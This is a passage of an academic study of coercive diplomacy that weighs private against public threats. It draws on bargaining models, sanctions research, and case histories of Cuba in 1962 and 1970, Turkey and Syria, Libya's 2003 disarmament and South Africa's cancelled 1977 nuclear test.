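In *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, an undergraduate thesis, Glick-Unterman (2020) found signs of a similar pattern in American behaviour. He used more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue the verbal threats and military mobilisations American presidents had used to try to compel other states since 1970. Beyond a certain point, costlier signals were associated with less capitulation. Case studies of the months before the 1991 and 2003 wars against Iraq suggest that presidents sent the costliest signals when compellence was already likely to fail. By then the signals also served to prepare for war and to show that force was a last resort. The thesis compares signals by cost, not publicity, but public ultimatums probably cluster in the same late, unpromising stage, because a president who wants to justify a war needs an audience.

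Governments also choose publicity according to what is at stake. Baum (2004), in *Going Private*, argues that American presidents tend to handle a crisis privately when its strategic stakes are fairly modest. Private demands may therefore succeed more often because they are smaller, or less often because the target can tell that the coercer does not care very much. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) argues that governments enforcing nuclear rules publicise violations selectively if they understand the risks of exposure, which shows everyone how common cheating is and makes the cheat look more dangerous to other states. The violations that become public are therefore not a representative sample of the ones officials know about.

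### When the coercer asks for more

A success rate also doesn't measure how much the coercer asked for, and coercers adjust their demands to the target. Sechser uses a formal model to work out the consequences.

Suppose a coercer wants part of a province worth 100 to each side, and each has an even chance of winning a war for all of it. Fighting would lower the coercer's payoff by 10, a tough target's by 10, and a weak target's by 30. The coercer cannot tell which kind of target it faces. A tough target expects to end a war with 40, so it will give up to 60 to avoid one. A weak target expects 20 and will give up to 80. The coercer can ask for 60 and be sure of getting it, or ask for 80 and risk a war with a tough target.

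The coercer does better by asking for 80 only if the chance that the target is tough is below 50 percent. If the chance is 40 percent, it asks for 80 and four demands in ten fail, while at 60 percent it asks for only 60 and none fail. Threats in this model therefore succeed more often against targets that seem tougher, because the coercer demands less of them.

The same adjustment could hide the benefit of secrecy altogether. Suppose the coercer knows that the target is tough, and that yielding in public would humiliate its leader by the equivalent of 15. The target will then give up at most 45 in public and 60 in a private deal that cannot leak. If the coercer always asks for the most it can get, every demand succeeds either way. A researcher would find no difference between the two success rates, although the coercer gets a third more territory in private. Sechser's dataset records the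 type of each demand but not its size, so it could not reveal this advantage even if it also recorded which demands were secret.

### Threatened and imposed sanctions

Scholars of economic sanctions have dealt with a similar selection problem. A target that intends to give in does best to do so when threatened, before sanctions harm it. The sanctions that governments impose therefore fall mostly on targets that have decided to hold out, and anyone who studies only those cases will underestimate how well threats work. Consistent with this reasoning, many attempts at economic coercion end at the threat stage, and these have produced significantly larger concessions than attempts in which sanctions followed.

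Newer datasets include threats for this reason. *Post-Cold War Sanctioning by the EU, the US, and the UN* (Weber and Schneider 2020) describes one with 326 cases of threatened and imposed sanctions between 1989 and 2015. These data support the suspicion that coercion often succeeds at the threat stage, when it gets little attention. They are much weaker evidence about secrecy, because an early threat is not necessarily private. Governments often threaten sanctions in speeches and draft laws, and the data cannot include threats that left no trace.

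*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, applies the selection argument to nuclear weapons. The "secret" in the title refers to a success that researchers had overlooked, not to secret negotiations. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made the American threat of sanctions credible. Miller argues that sanctions have since failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but have deterred other states from starting them.

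The success rate of imposed sanctions can greatly understate the effect of a sanctions policy. Suppose that 20 governments are tempted to start a nuclear weapons programme. The threat of sanctions dissuades 15, and actual sanctions stop one of the five that go ahead. Imposed sanctions succeed only 20 percent of the time, yet the policy changes the behaviour of 16 of the 20 governments. A review roundtable on Miller's later book at ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, makes the general point that leaders anticipate sanctions when they decide whether to pursue the bomb, which makes the effect of sanctions very hard to observe.

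Brown University's article about Nicholas Miller's research, *Nicholas Miller*, also reports that the more a country depended on the United States, the less likely it was to start a programme. Iran and Iraq, which hardly depended on the United States, were the only countries to start new programmes after 1980. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to coerce a rival, since rivals usually try not to depend on each other. The finding about existing programmes is also discouraging, because halting one takes compellence.

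The American threat in Miller's cases was open, but leaders may have been able to give in to it with little humiliation, as they might with a private demand. The law threatened every potential violator rather than singling one out, and a government that never starts a programme has nothing to dismantle in front of its public. Deterrence is also probably easier than compellence, and Miller's comparison cannot separate the two effects.

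Threats of sanctions also depend on coercive assurance. CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) stresses that such threats deter a government only if it believes it can avoid the sanctions by holding back.

### Publicity and political prisoners

The closest thing to a controlled test of publicity comes from human rights diplomacy. In *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, Myrick and Weinstein studied #Freethe20, an American government campaign that publicised the cases of 20 women imprisoned for political reasons. They compared the women's release rate with those of two other groups: women the State Department had considered for the campaign, and women the same governments were holding at the same time. The first group is especially valuable because it shows what happened to plausible candidates who did not get the publicity. Both comparisons suggest that the campaign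 was highly effective.

The public campaign had its main effect in Washington. Myrick and Weinstein interviewed American officials and analysed media coverage, and found little sign that the campaign had worked by damaging the foreign governments' reputations or by mobilising people abroad. Officials in Washington had been putting other interests in these countries ahead of the prisoners. The publicity broke this deadlock, and diplomats could then press for releases in private and offer specific inducements. *Making Sense of Human Rights Diplomacy*, the Freeman Spogli Institute's summary of a talk by Weinstein, says that foreign governments responded most when private coercive diplomacy accompanied the public pressure.

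A researcher who coded these cases simply as public would credit publicity with concessions that diplomats had negotiated in private. The inducements may also explain some of the releases.

Research on China suggests that timing matters too. Gruffydd-Jones recounts that China released its most famous dissident, Wei Jingsheng, in September 1993, nine days before the vote on whether Beijing would host the 2000 Olympics. Foreigners had campaigned for him for 14 years, and he later said that prisoners like him would not be free without such campaigns. But he had already served all but six months of his sentence, and the Olympic vote gave Beijing an unusual reason to please foreigners.

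Inkstick's *Protest Projection Part II* reports on a comparison of many such cases. When international attention came early, a prisoner was 70 percent more likely to go free before being sentenced. After sentencing the effect disappeared, and attention may have reduced the chance of early release. One explanation is that officials can drop a case before the verdict without contradicting themselves, but afterwards they have to overrule a court while foreigners are watching. This would fit the idea that publicity does the most harm once a government has publicly committed itself. Prisoners who attracted attention only after sentencing may also have differed from the others in ways that made release less likely.

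These results are a poor guide to security disputes between rivals. Releasing one prisoner hardly weakens a government, which can call the release an act of mercy and arrest the person again later. A government that gives up a weapons programme loses something it may need against the state making the demand. The American campaign also did not rely on a threat of force.

The State Department's longer list would be worth copying, though. Officials must sometimes consider making a security demand public and then decide against it. If archives preserve enough of those discussions, historians could compare how targets responded after such decisions with how they responded after similar demands went public. This would still miss demands that left no record, but it would no longer compare targets that have just refused a private demand with targets that are hearing one for the first time.

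## Two Soviet withdrawals from Cuba, 1962 and 1970

American archives preserve at least one such discussion, from September 1970, when President Richard Nixon and his advisers learned that the Soviet Union seemed to be building a submarine base in Cuba and decided to object in private. Eight years earlier, President John F. Kennedy had demanded on television that the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from Cuba. The Soviet Union gave way both times, but the two demands differed in much more than publicity, and neither was wholly public or wholly private.

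### A public demand and a secret promise

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba that could reach the United States. He announced a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, and called on the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to remove the missiles.

Excerpts from the letters that followed appear in *Soviet Military Buildup in Cuba and Crisis in Jordan*, a State Department collection of records from 1970. On 26 October Khrushchev wrote that Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be in Cuba if the United States promised not to invade it. In a second message, broadcast the next day, he also asked that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles, which he called "analogous means," from Turkey and that both governments declare their pledges at the United Nations. Kennedy answered the first letter and left Turkey out of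 his reply.

Kennedy handled the missiles in Turkey secretly. That evening his brother Robert gave the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, the private warning that Sechser counts as a compellent threat. At the same meeting, Robert also promised that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within a few months, as long as the Soviets kept the promise secret. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he had ordered the missiles in Cuba dismantled and shipped home, mentioning only Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba. The Jupiters left Turkey by the end of April 1963.

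The secrecy protected Kennedy at home and among his allies. Congressional elections were nine days away, and an open trade would have let Republicans say that Khrushchev had gained something by threatening the United States. The Turkish government wanted to keep the missiles, and other NATO members might have concluded that Washington would bargain away their defences to protect itself. Kennedy told only a handful of advisers and did not tell his vice president, Lyndon Johnson. When Khrushchev set out the bargain in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back. Six of Kennedy's former advisers publicly acknowledged the promise in 1982.

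The secrecy made matters worse for Khrushchev. He had publicly demanded the removal of the Jupiters on Saturday, then appeared to settle without it on Sunday. Even the public American promise not to invade Cuba was hard for him to point to. Kennedy had made it conditional on inspections in Cuba, which Fidel Castro refused to allow, so the United States never formally gave it. In December Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that everyone could see the Soviet withdrawal, while American compliance could not be "as clearly demonstrated". He asked Kennedy to register both sides' commitments with the United Nations, but the talks on a formal text ended without agreement.

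The promise about Turkey reduced what Khrushchev lost by complying (v) but not the humiliation (h). It may not have affected his decision to withdraw, which he had probably made before Dobrynin's report of the offer reached him. If so, he accepted a severe public humiliation because he thought the alternative could be nuclear war.

Private messages still mattered during the crisis. Framel (2023, *Assessing Credibility*) finds that Kennedy and Khrushchev both struggled to make their interests believable, but each thought the other's private messages were closer to his real position than his public ones. Framel also concludes that public and private signals depended on each other. The 1962 case is therefore a poor guide to how well a private threat would work without a public confrontation.

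### Did the secret cost Khrushchev his job?

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and Cuba was among their complaints. His opponents drafted a long indictment, usually attributed to Dmitry Polyansky, a member of the party's top committee. In it, they complained that the Soviet Union had lost prestige and had had to accept every American condition, even the inspection of its ships. They wrote as if Khrushchev had got nothing in return for retreating, which is how the secrecy had made it look.

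Most of the complaints, however, concerned domestic matters. Harvests had been poor, and in 1963 the government had to buy grain abroad. Khrushchev had split the party's organisation into industrial and agricultural branches, which threatened many officials' careers, and he bullied colleagues and changed policy without consulting them. The speech to the Central Committee justifying his removal dwelt on these failings, and his opponents apparently never delivered the longer indictment. They had also left him in office for two years after he withdrew the missiles.

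The secrecy of the American promise explains Khrushchev's fall even less well than the retreat does. Members of the top committee, who were best placed to remove him, heard about the promise at the time. The secrecy hurt him more among army officers, lower party officials and foreign communists, especially the Chinese, who accused him of capitulating. An open trade would have helped his defenders answer these critics, but it would not have calmed colleagues who feared for their posts.

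The retreat may have had more effect on Soviet military spending. While the missiles were leaving Cuba, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator, "You Americans will never be able to do this to us again." In *Cienfuegos*, a memorandum written for the White House in October 1970, Helmut Sonnenfeldt suggested that some people in Moscow had supported the missile venture expecting it to fail, because a humiliation would make the military's demands for money irresistible. He admitted the theory was fanciful and that nobody could prove it. It is easier to believe that the retreat strengthened those who already wanted more missiles. But the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1962 and had reason to build more anyway.

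### The discovery at Cienfuegos

On 4 August 1970 Yuli Vorontsov, who was running the Soviet embassy in Washington while Dobrynin was away, asked Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, to confirm the 1962 understanding. Kissinger confirmed it three days later, saying that the United States would not use force to change Cuba's government and that it understood the Soviet Union to be promising to keep offensive and nuclear weapons off Cuban soil. A member of his staff checked the old letters and reported that the understanding was only implicit and that the two governments had never completed it.

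Within weeks American reconnaissance aircraft photographed new construction in Cienfuegos Bay, on Cuba's southern coast. On 18 September Kissinger told Nixon that a submarine tender, a ship that supplies and repairs submarines, was beside four new mooring buoys. Kissinger reported in *Recent Soviet Naval Activity in Cuba* that submarine nets had appeared across the approach since 12 September. There were also new barracks on an island in the bay. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, pointed out that the island had soccer fields but no baseball fields, which suggested the residents were not Cuban.

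Officials disagreed about how much the base mattered. The military chiefs calculated that it would let missile submarines spend more time on patrol, with the same effect as enlarging the Soviet missile submarine force by about a third. Kissinger thought the gain was marginal because such submarines already patrolled off the American east coast. He also doubted that the base broke any international understanding, and everyone at a meeting on 19 September agreed with him that it was comparable to an American submarine base on the Black Sea.

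A memorandum in Kissinger's name, prepared for a National Security Council meeting on 23 September, compared four responses: quiet diplomacy with Moscow, an approach to Castro, a firm private demand backed by readiness for confrontation, and an immediate ultimatum. According to the memorandum, a public ultimatum "gives the Soviets no graceful way out". After a firm private demand, the Soviets could still leave without losing face. William Hyland, a Soviet specialist on Kissinger's staff, predicted that they would protest and bargain but would withdraw if the Americans let them do it quietly.

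At the meeting Nixon said he wanted two lines, a calm one for the public and a tough one for the Soviets. He argued that a belligerent public stance would force Moscow to respond in kind, which is close to the argument for secrecy. He also warned that opponents could exploit the news in the coming congressional elections. Secretary of State William Rogers said it would be disastrous if the story broke before the vote. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, doubted they could keep it quiet for long, since members of Congress had already asked him about it three times. He wanted the Soviets to hear the American position before the newspapers did.

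### The disclosure and the private demand

On the morning of 25 September Kissinger met Dobrynin to discuss a possible summit and did not mention Cuba. The Pentagon, Laird's own department, spoiled the plan that afternoon when it misunderstood its instructions and released full details of the Soviet activity. Kissinger responded with the cautious public statement that officials had prepared in case of a leak. He saw Dobrynin again at 5:30 and recorded that the ambassador's face was ashen.

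Kissinger told him that the White House knew there was a base but had deliberately spoken as if it were unsure, so that the Soviet Union could withdraw without a public confrontation. He said that if the ships left, especially the tender, the United States would treat the affair as a training exercise and say no more about it. If construction continued, it was prepared to take other measures, including public ones.

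Kissinger made the demand privately, with a coercive assurance of silence. As an inducement, he also told Dobrynin at the same meeting that Nixon was willing in principle to hold a summit in Moscow the following year. Dobrynin asked why he had to deliver good news and bad news together.

Kissinger's account made the public statement sound more generous than it was. Officials had worked out the wording the day before, when he asked for something that would keep Americans calm but still worry the Soviets enough to close the base. The statement was meant as much to avoid an election-year uproar as to spare Moscow. The uncertainty was also partly real. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, had said on 24 September that he wanted more information before deciding what was going on, and nobody had seen a submarine using the facility. On the day Kissinger claimed to have no illusions, Hyland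 warned him that the evidence for a Soviet base consisted mainly of photographs of barracks and a soccer field, and of ships that had since left.

Two Soviet ships, a salvage vessel and a landing ship, sailed for home the next day. On 6 October Dobrynin brought a written reply in which the Soviet government declared that it had not contradicted the 1962 understanding at Cienfuegos and would not do so in future. He added that Soviet submarines might still visit Cuban ports, but not in an operational capacity. Hyland called the reply conciliatory but deliberately ambiguous, because Moscow could keep the facilities and promise only not to use them for missile submarines.

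Kissinger tried to remove the ambiguity with a note on 9 October that defined what the United States would regard as a base. It ruled out:

- facilities for storing or handling nuclear weapons
- moving nuclear weapons on or off ships in Cuban ports
- repair facilities on shore for submarines or surface ships
- the long-term presence of tenders that could support ships armed with nuclear missiles
- communications facilities for submarines

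That night Dobrynin telephoned to ask whether the ban on repair facilities covered all ships or only those that could carry nuclear missiles. Kissinger said it covered only the latter. Admiral Rembrandt Robinson had deliberately included every kind of naval repair facility in the draft he sent Kissinger, because the Soviets could convert one quickly. Kissinger conceded the point in a short call that neither the American nor the Soviet public heard about.

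The tender left Cienfuegos on 10 October. Three days later the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union was not building, and had not built, a military base in Cuba. Minutes of a White House meeting that morning, the State Department's *Restricted SRG/WSAG on Cienfuegos*, record that Kissinger did not want officials to claim they had forced the Soviets to back down. But Nixon also did not want people to think nothing had ever been there, so the Pentagon would announce that the tender had gone. If damaging stories appeared, Nixon would leak the whole sequence of events. American silence thus depended partly on press coverage of the administration, which Moscow could not control.

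### What Moscow gave up and what it tried again

The most lasting concession was Soviet acceptance that the 1962 letters applied to submarines. The letters dealt with missiles and bombers based in Cuba, and nobody had settled whether they also covered submarines. U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the meeting on 13 October that this acceptance was a major gain.

The physical withdrawal was less impressive. Kissinger's *Status of Soviet Submarine Support Facilities at Cienfuegos, Cuba* reports that the tender went only as far as the Cuban port of Mariel and was back in Cienfuegos on 7 November. Later that month it left for five days and returned again. The Soviets had removed the guns around the harbour and stopped work on a probable communications site. But the buoys, nets and barracks remained, as did two barges of a type that usually served nuclear submarines. Kissinger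 calculated that the facilities could let missile submarines spend about 25 percent more time on patrol. He had no firm evidence that the Soviets had abandoned the project. On 3 December, Robinson (1970) reported in *Cuba* that the tender was moving with a guided-missile frigate and an oil supply ship.

On 21 May 1971, the day after the two governments announced progress in their arms control talks, Kissinger saw a report that a submarine and a tender (a support vessel) were about to visit Cuba. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records his complaint to Dobrynin that a tender alone was enough to make Cienfuegos a base. Dobrynin replied that the Soviet leadership monitored nuclear submarines but left conventional ships to the defence ministry. He accepted that nuclear submarines, and submarines carrying offensive weapons, could not be serviced in Cuba.

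*Confrontation Confidential*, a 2023 study from Ohio State University, treats the episode as a success for compellence. It concludes that the United States made the Soviet Union abandon the base, and that further negotiations, which ended that May, restricted how Soviet tenders could operate in the region. But the bargaining took eight months, and the tender first returned within four weeks of its departure. A secret promise leaves no public text to hold a government to, so the Soviet Union could test how the United States understood the word "base" without appearing to break its word. The United States could object only by going back to Dobrynin or exposing the whole affair.

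These records contain little Soviet explanation of why Moscow withdrew. The Soviet government denied everything in its notes and press articles, and Vorontsov told the Egyptian ambassador that the work merely improved a Cuban port. Dobrynin was more revealing in May 1971. He said that when he had visited Moscow for a party congress, the military had been outraged at his understanding with Kissinger. The officers thought that if the Soviet Union accepted any limits, the Americans would keep pressing until it could not operate in the Caribbean at all.

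If Dobrynin was telling the truth, the secrecy had not hidden the concession from the officers in Moscow, the people most likely to resent it. But they worried less about the humiliation of yielding than about further demands, which a private deal does little to prevent. Dobrynin also had a reason to exaggerate their anger, since he was asking Kissinger to stop complaining about Soviet ships. One of his remarks supports the argument for privacy more directly. He indicated that he would have tried to reverse the visit if TASS had not already announced it. He gave up nothing by saying so, but the remark fits the idea that a government finds it harder to back down from something it has said in public.

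### How much the quiet explains

The Soviet Union had less to lose by yielding in 1970. Its missiles in Cuba had substantially changed the strategic balance in 1962, as Johnson pointed out, whereas Packard thought that the base at Cienfuegos did not change it very much. Withdrawing a tender was also easier than shipping home missiles that the world had seen in photographs. A government may give up something of little value whether the demand is public or private.

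Because of the 1962 understanding, TASS only had to say that the Soviet Union was still keeping a promise it had made eight years before, and did not have to announce a new policy or a retreat. Kissinger had confirmed the American half of the understanding in August, before anyone knew of the construction, so his confirmation did not look like a reward for withdrawing. Few targets of a private demand have such an excuse. Without the public crisis of 1962, the Soviets would have had no understanding to cite and less reason to believe that Americans would risk a confrontation over Cuba.

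The 1970 demand was not completely private either. By the time Kissinger made it, the Pentagon had told reporters about the base. The disclosure may have helped him, because Nixon would have found it harder to ignore the construction once it was public. Within four days, three senators had told the State Department that they could not stay silent much longer. The first Soviet ships left a day after both the press disclosure and the private threat, so their departure cannot show which mattered. The outcome supports a mixed approach, in which the dispute is public but the threat and terms are private, at least as well as it supports full secrecy.

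Nixon would have wanted privacy even if it had done nothing for Soviet leaders. He faced an election, he was dealing with a crisis in Jordan, and he hoped for a summit. *The Submarines of September* (Haney 1996), a Georgetown University case study, describes a disagreement between Nixon and Kissinger over how to respond. *Confrontation Confidential* adds that Kissinger used the affair to undermine rivals and gain control over policy, which was easier in a private channel that ran through him. Privacy also spared the administration an awkward argument. At a lunch on 1 October, Vorontsov remarked that the United States kept submarine bases abroad but objected when the Soviet Union might get one. Other governments would have raised the same point in a public dispute.

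Given these differences, the comparison only modestly supports the argument for secrecy. The private channel in 1970 made it easy for Moscow to deny that it was retreating, and Hyland had predicted that Moscow would retreat if it could do so quietly. But the public demand of 1962 won a larger concession, and the Soviet missiles did not come back, though the risk of war was far greater.

### Turkey's open threat to Syria, 1998

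A public threat can also work without a secret promise to soften it. Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had been fighting the Turkish state since 1984, lived in Damascus under Syrian protection, though Syria denied that he was there. Turkey had tried ordinary diplomacy for years, but security agreements in 1987 and 1992 had not led Syria to expel him.

In mid-September 1998 the commander of Turkey's land forces warned in a speech near the Syrian border that Turkey's patience was running out. On 1 October President Süleyman Demirel told parliament that Turkey reserved the right to retaliate against Syria, and Turkish troops gathered near the border. Öcalan left Syria on 9 October.

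The threat was credible and dangerous to ignore. Turkey had a much stronger army, Syria had lost its Soviet patron, and Turkey had recently begun military cooperation with Israel, Syria's other main enemy. Öcalan helped Syria put pressure on Turkey, but Syria's survival did not depend on him. In the threshold for conceding, v was therefore low, while p and c were high.

Giving in was probably not very humiliating either. President Hafez al-Assad had ruled for almost three decades and controlled the press, so he had little to fear from voters or rivals. President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt travelled between the two capitals as a mediator, so Assad could also present his decision as a response to a fellow Arab leader.

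Publicity may have added credibility that the earlier diplomacy lacked, since Turkey's leaders would have looked weak if they had threatened Syria in parliament and then done nothing. But they also moved troops, and a private warning backed by the same troops might have succeeded. The case does show that an open threat doesn't always make a target more determined to resist.

Even here, Syria could still deny part of its concession. In the agreement the two governments reached at Adana on 20 October, Syria declared that Öcalan was not in the country and that it would not let him enter. By then this was true, and Assad did not have to admit that he had ever sheltered Öcalan.

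## Quiet demands to stop nuclear weapons programmes

Syria gave up little when it expelled Öcalan, but a government that has spent years trying to build a nuclear weapon has far more to lose by backing down. The United States has privately pressed several such governments to stop. These cases are the closest historical record of how a state responds when a foreign power wants it to abandon a prized technical programme. Some of the demands succeeded, but it is harder to show that they succeeded because they were private, and several of the concessions did not last.

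### Libya's secret talks in 2003

Muammar Qaddafi took power in Libya in 1969 and began trying to acquire nuclear weapons the following year. By the 1990s his government faced United Nations sanctions for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and separate American sanctions for a longer list of complaints. In 1998 the United States and Britain offered to end the UN sanctions if Libya handed over two suspects in the bombing. The American sanctions would remain until Libya gave up its weapons programmes. Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999. *They Will Laugh at Us*, the Libya chapter of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion*, treats separating the two sets of sanctions as essential, because a target that faces one punishment for two offences gains nothing by correcting only one.

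Threats alone did not persuade Qaddafi to give up his nuclear programme. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, according to Libya's foreign minister, President George W. Bush sent word through the president of Algeria that Libya could get rid of its weapons of mass destruction or Bush would destroy them. Within months Libya had paid between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. The seller was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who ran a black market in nuclear technology.

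In early 2003 Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam contacted MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, and said Libya wanted to clear the air about its weapons. Talks began in March, shortly before the invasion of Iraq. At the first three-way meeting, in Geneva in April, Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 met Musa Kusa, Libya's intelligence chief. The meeting was nearly exposed that morning when Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, walked into the hotel's breakfast room while Kappes and his British colleague were waiting there. The colleague rushed off to send the Libyans to another floor.

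The talks made little progress over the summer. When Kappes and Allen met Qaddafi in Tripoli in September, he said he wanted to "clean the file" but angrily denied having the weapons.

CIA informants inside Khan's network led the agency to a shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya on a German-owned ship, the BBC China. Early in October the CIA and MI6 stopped the ship at the Italian port of Taranto. They removed five containers, which the manifest listed as used machine parts, and let the ship continue to Libya.

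John Bolton, the State Department's senior arms control official, did not know about the talks and planned to announce the seizure at a press conference. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, decided that the seizure would help the negotiations more if they revealed it only to the Libyans, and George Tenet, the CIA director, stopped Bolton from speaking. On 7 October Allen and Kappes flew to Libya and showed Kusa the proof. Kappes reportedly told him, "You are the drowning man and I am the lifeguard."

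Less than two weeks later, Libya let in a secret team of American and British experts. Over ten days its officials disclosed more about their missiles and chemical weapons but insisted that they had wanted only nuclear power. On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes gave the Libyans a recording of Khan and the head of their nuclear programme discussing centrifuges. According to a Libyan record of the meeting, which British journalists later found, Kappes said that in other circumstances the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, might have talked about such information at the United Nations. He then delivered a message of friendship from Bush. During a second visit in December, the Libyans admitted that they had wanted a bomb and handed over designs for a warhead.

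Kappes's remark about Powell worked much like the hostile press statement that Clinton showed Sharif at Blair House. The Americans were offering discretion and hinting that it depended on Libya's cooperation.

In mid-December American troops in Iraq pulled Saddam Hussein out of the hole where he was hiding, and television stations around the world showed the pictures. Qaddafi hesitated, and Libya suggested postponing the announcement. William Tobey, who worked on Bush's National Security Council staff, recalls that Qaddafi did not want to look as if he had capitulated to Washington, and feared that the United States would attack Libya once it admitted to having banned weapons. Blair telephoned him and promised that a clear public statement would bring a positive response. On 19 December Libya's foreign minister announced that the country had decided "with its own free will" to give up the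 weapons. Qaddafi endorsed the statement in one written sentence, and Bush and Blair publicly welcomed it.

### Saving face or trusting the promise

The case looks like a good example of the argument for secrecy. Qaddafi said he did not want to appear to capitulate, and nine months of televised threats would have made it hard to claim that Libya had acted of its own free will. He also left the announcement to his foreign minister. When the subject of Iraq came up earlier that year, he had told the same minister, "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD."

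But it is not clear whose laughter Qaddafi feared. Weeks's theory suggests that a personalist ruler who controls his own security forces has little to fear from insiders, though some of Qaddafi's officers had attempted a coup in 1993. He may have cared more about what other Arab governments thought, since he had originally wanted a bomb partly to make Libya a leading Arab power. The secret talks let him choose how to describe the concession, but those governments still learned about it at the same time as everyone else.

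Pauly thinks secrecy mattered mainly because it made the coercive assurance believable. In Pauly's account, Qaddafi took American threats seriously well before 2003 but suspected that the United States would try to overthrow him whatever he did. Secrecy reduced this fear in two ways.

Secrecy first kept out spoilers, people outside the negotiation who could wreck it or punish Libya after it complied. Bush gave the talks to the CIA, and neither Powell nor the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, was supposed to know. Bolton, whom the Libyans knew as a hardliner, heard about the deal only after the announcement. The Americans and the British also hid the talks from Israel, whose air force had bombed a Palestinian headquarters near Tunis in 1985 and might have been able to reach Libya. An Israeli parliamentary committee later complained about the secrecy. Excluding these people also gave Qaddafi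 some evidence that the Americans did not plan to overthrow him, because a government with that plan would have had more use for them.

Sharing the proof privately also helped. The Libyans worried that the Americans would collect a confession, walk out of the talks and use what they had learned to justify an attack. Once the CIA had shown them what it already knew, they could confess to those facts without telling it anything new. Libyan officials repeatedly admitted what the Americans and the British could prove and little else. The seized centrifuge parts would also have made a good public case for war, so keeping the seizure quiet suggested that Bush and Blair did not want a war. Seif al-Islam later said that their discretion about the seizure had reassured his father.

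This is plausible, but Seif al-Islam had an obvious interest in presenting a surrender as a friendly agreement. Secrecy also made the assurance less believable in one respect, because most of the American government had never heard of it and it carried little weight until somebody senior supported it. The Libyans complained that they were dealing with undercover intelligence officers and asked to meet somebody with enough authority to speak for the whole British government. Blair sent a senior official with a letter, and in December Bush sent Robert Joseph of the National Security Council staff to London to show that he personally supported the deal.

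Secrecy also protected American politicians from voters' anger. The Clinton administration kept its contacts with Libya quiet because the families of the Lockerbie victims would have been furious, and it suspended the talks during the 2000 election campaign for fear of leaks. Perhaps the main effect of secrecy was to let Washington offer terms that Qaddafi could accept.

Secrecy could lead a ruler to give up a nuclear programme either by sparing him humiliation or by making punishment after he complies less likely. Suppose he would lose 20 by giving up the programme, 20 from public humiliation and 100 from punishment, and thinks there is an even chance that the threat is real. His expected loss from refusing is 50. If he also sees a one-in-five chance that the coercer will punish him after he complies, his expected loss from complying in public is 60, so he refuses. Secrecy that removes the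 humiliation lowers the expected loss from complying to 40. Secrecy that leaves all the humiliation in place, but cuts the chance of punishment after compliance to one in twenty, lowers it to 45. He complies in both cases, so a historian who knows only that the demand was secret and that it worked cannot tell which effect was responsible.

Qaddafi's hesitation after Saddam's capture also fits both explanations, because the pictures made a concession look both more humiliating and more dangerous. The Libyan evidence for assurance covers more of the negotiation. Fear of a trap came up from March to December, while the worry about appearances is best documented at the end, when the two sides were arguing about wording. But Pauly was looking for evidence of assurance, and few official records from either side are available.

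Other explanations do not depend on secrecy. The Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq. Pauly replies that the threat had already become more believable in 2001 and that Libya responded by buying more centrifuges. Sanctions had also badly damaged the oil industry, and by 2003 Libya was producing half as much oil as at its 1970s peak. Libya may also have given up little of value. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Libyan officials, called the project more a plan than a programme, though Libya's leaders seem to have believed they were only a few years from a weapon.

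A deal that collapses when it becomes public can be more informative than one that succeeds in secret. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, briefly mentions such a case. In 1975 Brazil secretly agreed to cancel its order for German reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used reactor fuel, in exchange for American arms and security guarantees. The American press found out, and Brazil abandoned the agreement. The terms had not changed, so publicity probably made the difference. Brazil may have backed out to avoid humiliation, but exposure also gave opponents in both countries a chance to attack the deal.

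The assurance to Libya eventually failed. In 2006 Britain signed a joint letter with Libya renouncing force against each other. Five years later Britain and the United States intervened in Libya's civil war and helped overthrow Qaddafi. Excluding hawks from the 2003 talks had not bound the officials who held power in 2011. According to *New York Times* interviews that Pauly cites, nobody in the White House meetings discussed what the intervention would teach other governments that Washington wanted to disarm.

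### A cancelled test in South Africa

South Africa yielded within days to a similar private demand in 1977, but it gave up much less. The white minority government had drilled two test shafts hundreds of feet deep in the Kalahari Desert, according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, Pauly's chapter on the case. Officials said they were looking for water, but local farmers knew there was none and called the holes "the atom shafts".

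Soviet satellites photographed the site in July, and on 6 August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Jimmy Carter about it. Two days later TASS announced that South Africa was planning a nuclear test, so the accusation was public before Washington made its demand. On 18 August the American ambassador privately warned Pik Botha, the foreign minister, that a test, or any further step towards a nuclear explosive, would have "the most serious consequences" for relations. He added that the matter might come before the UN Security Council. France threatened to withhold fuel for a nuclear power station.

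Botha denied everything and asked for evidence. The next day the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, offered to show him photographs and listed what was in them, including a drilling rig, power lines, an airstrip and a patrol road. Botha later remembered the ambassador laying ten or twelve pictures on his desk.

Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, recommended learning as much as possible about what South Africa was really doing. Carter wrote "no" beside the recommendation and said the aim was to prevent a test. He was willing to help the South Africans save face, and wrote, "If they have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so".

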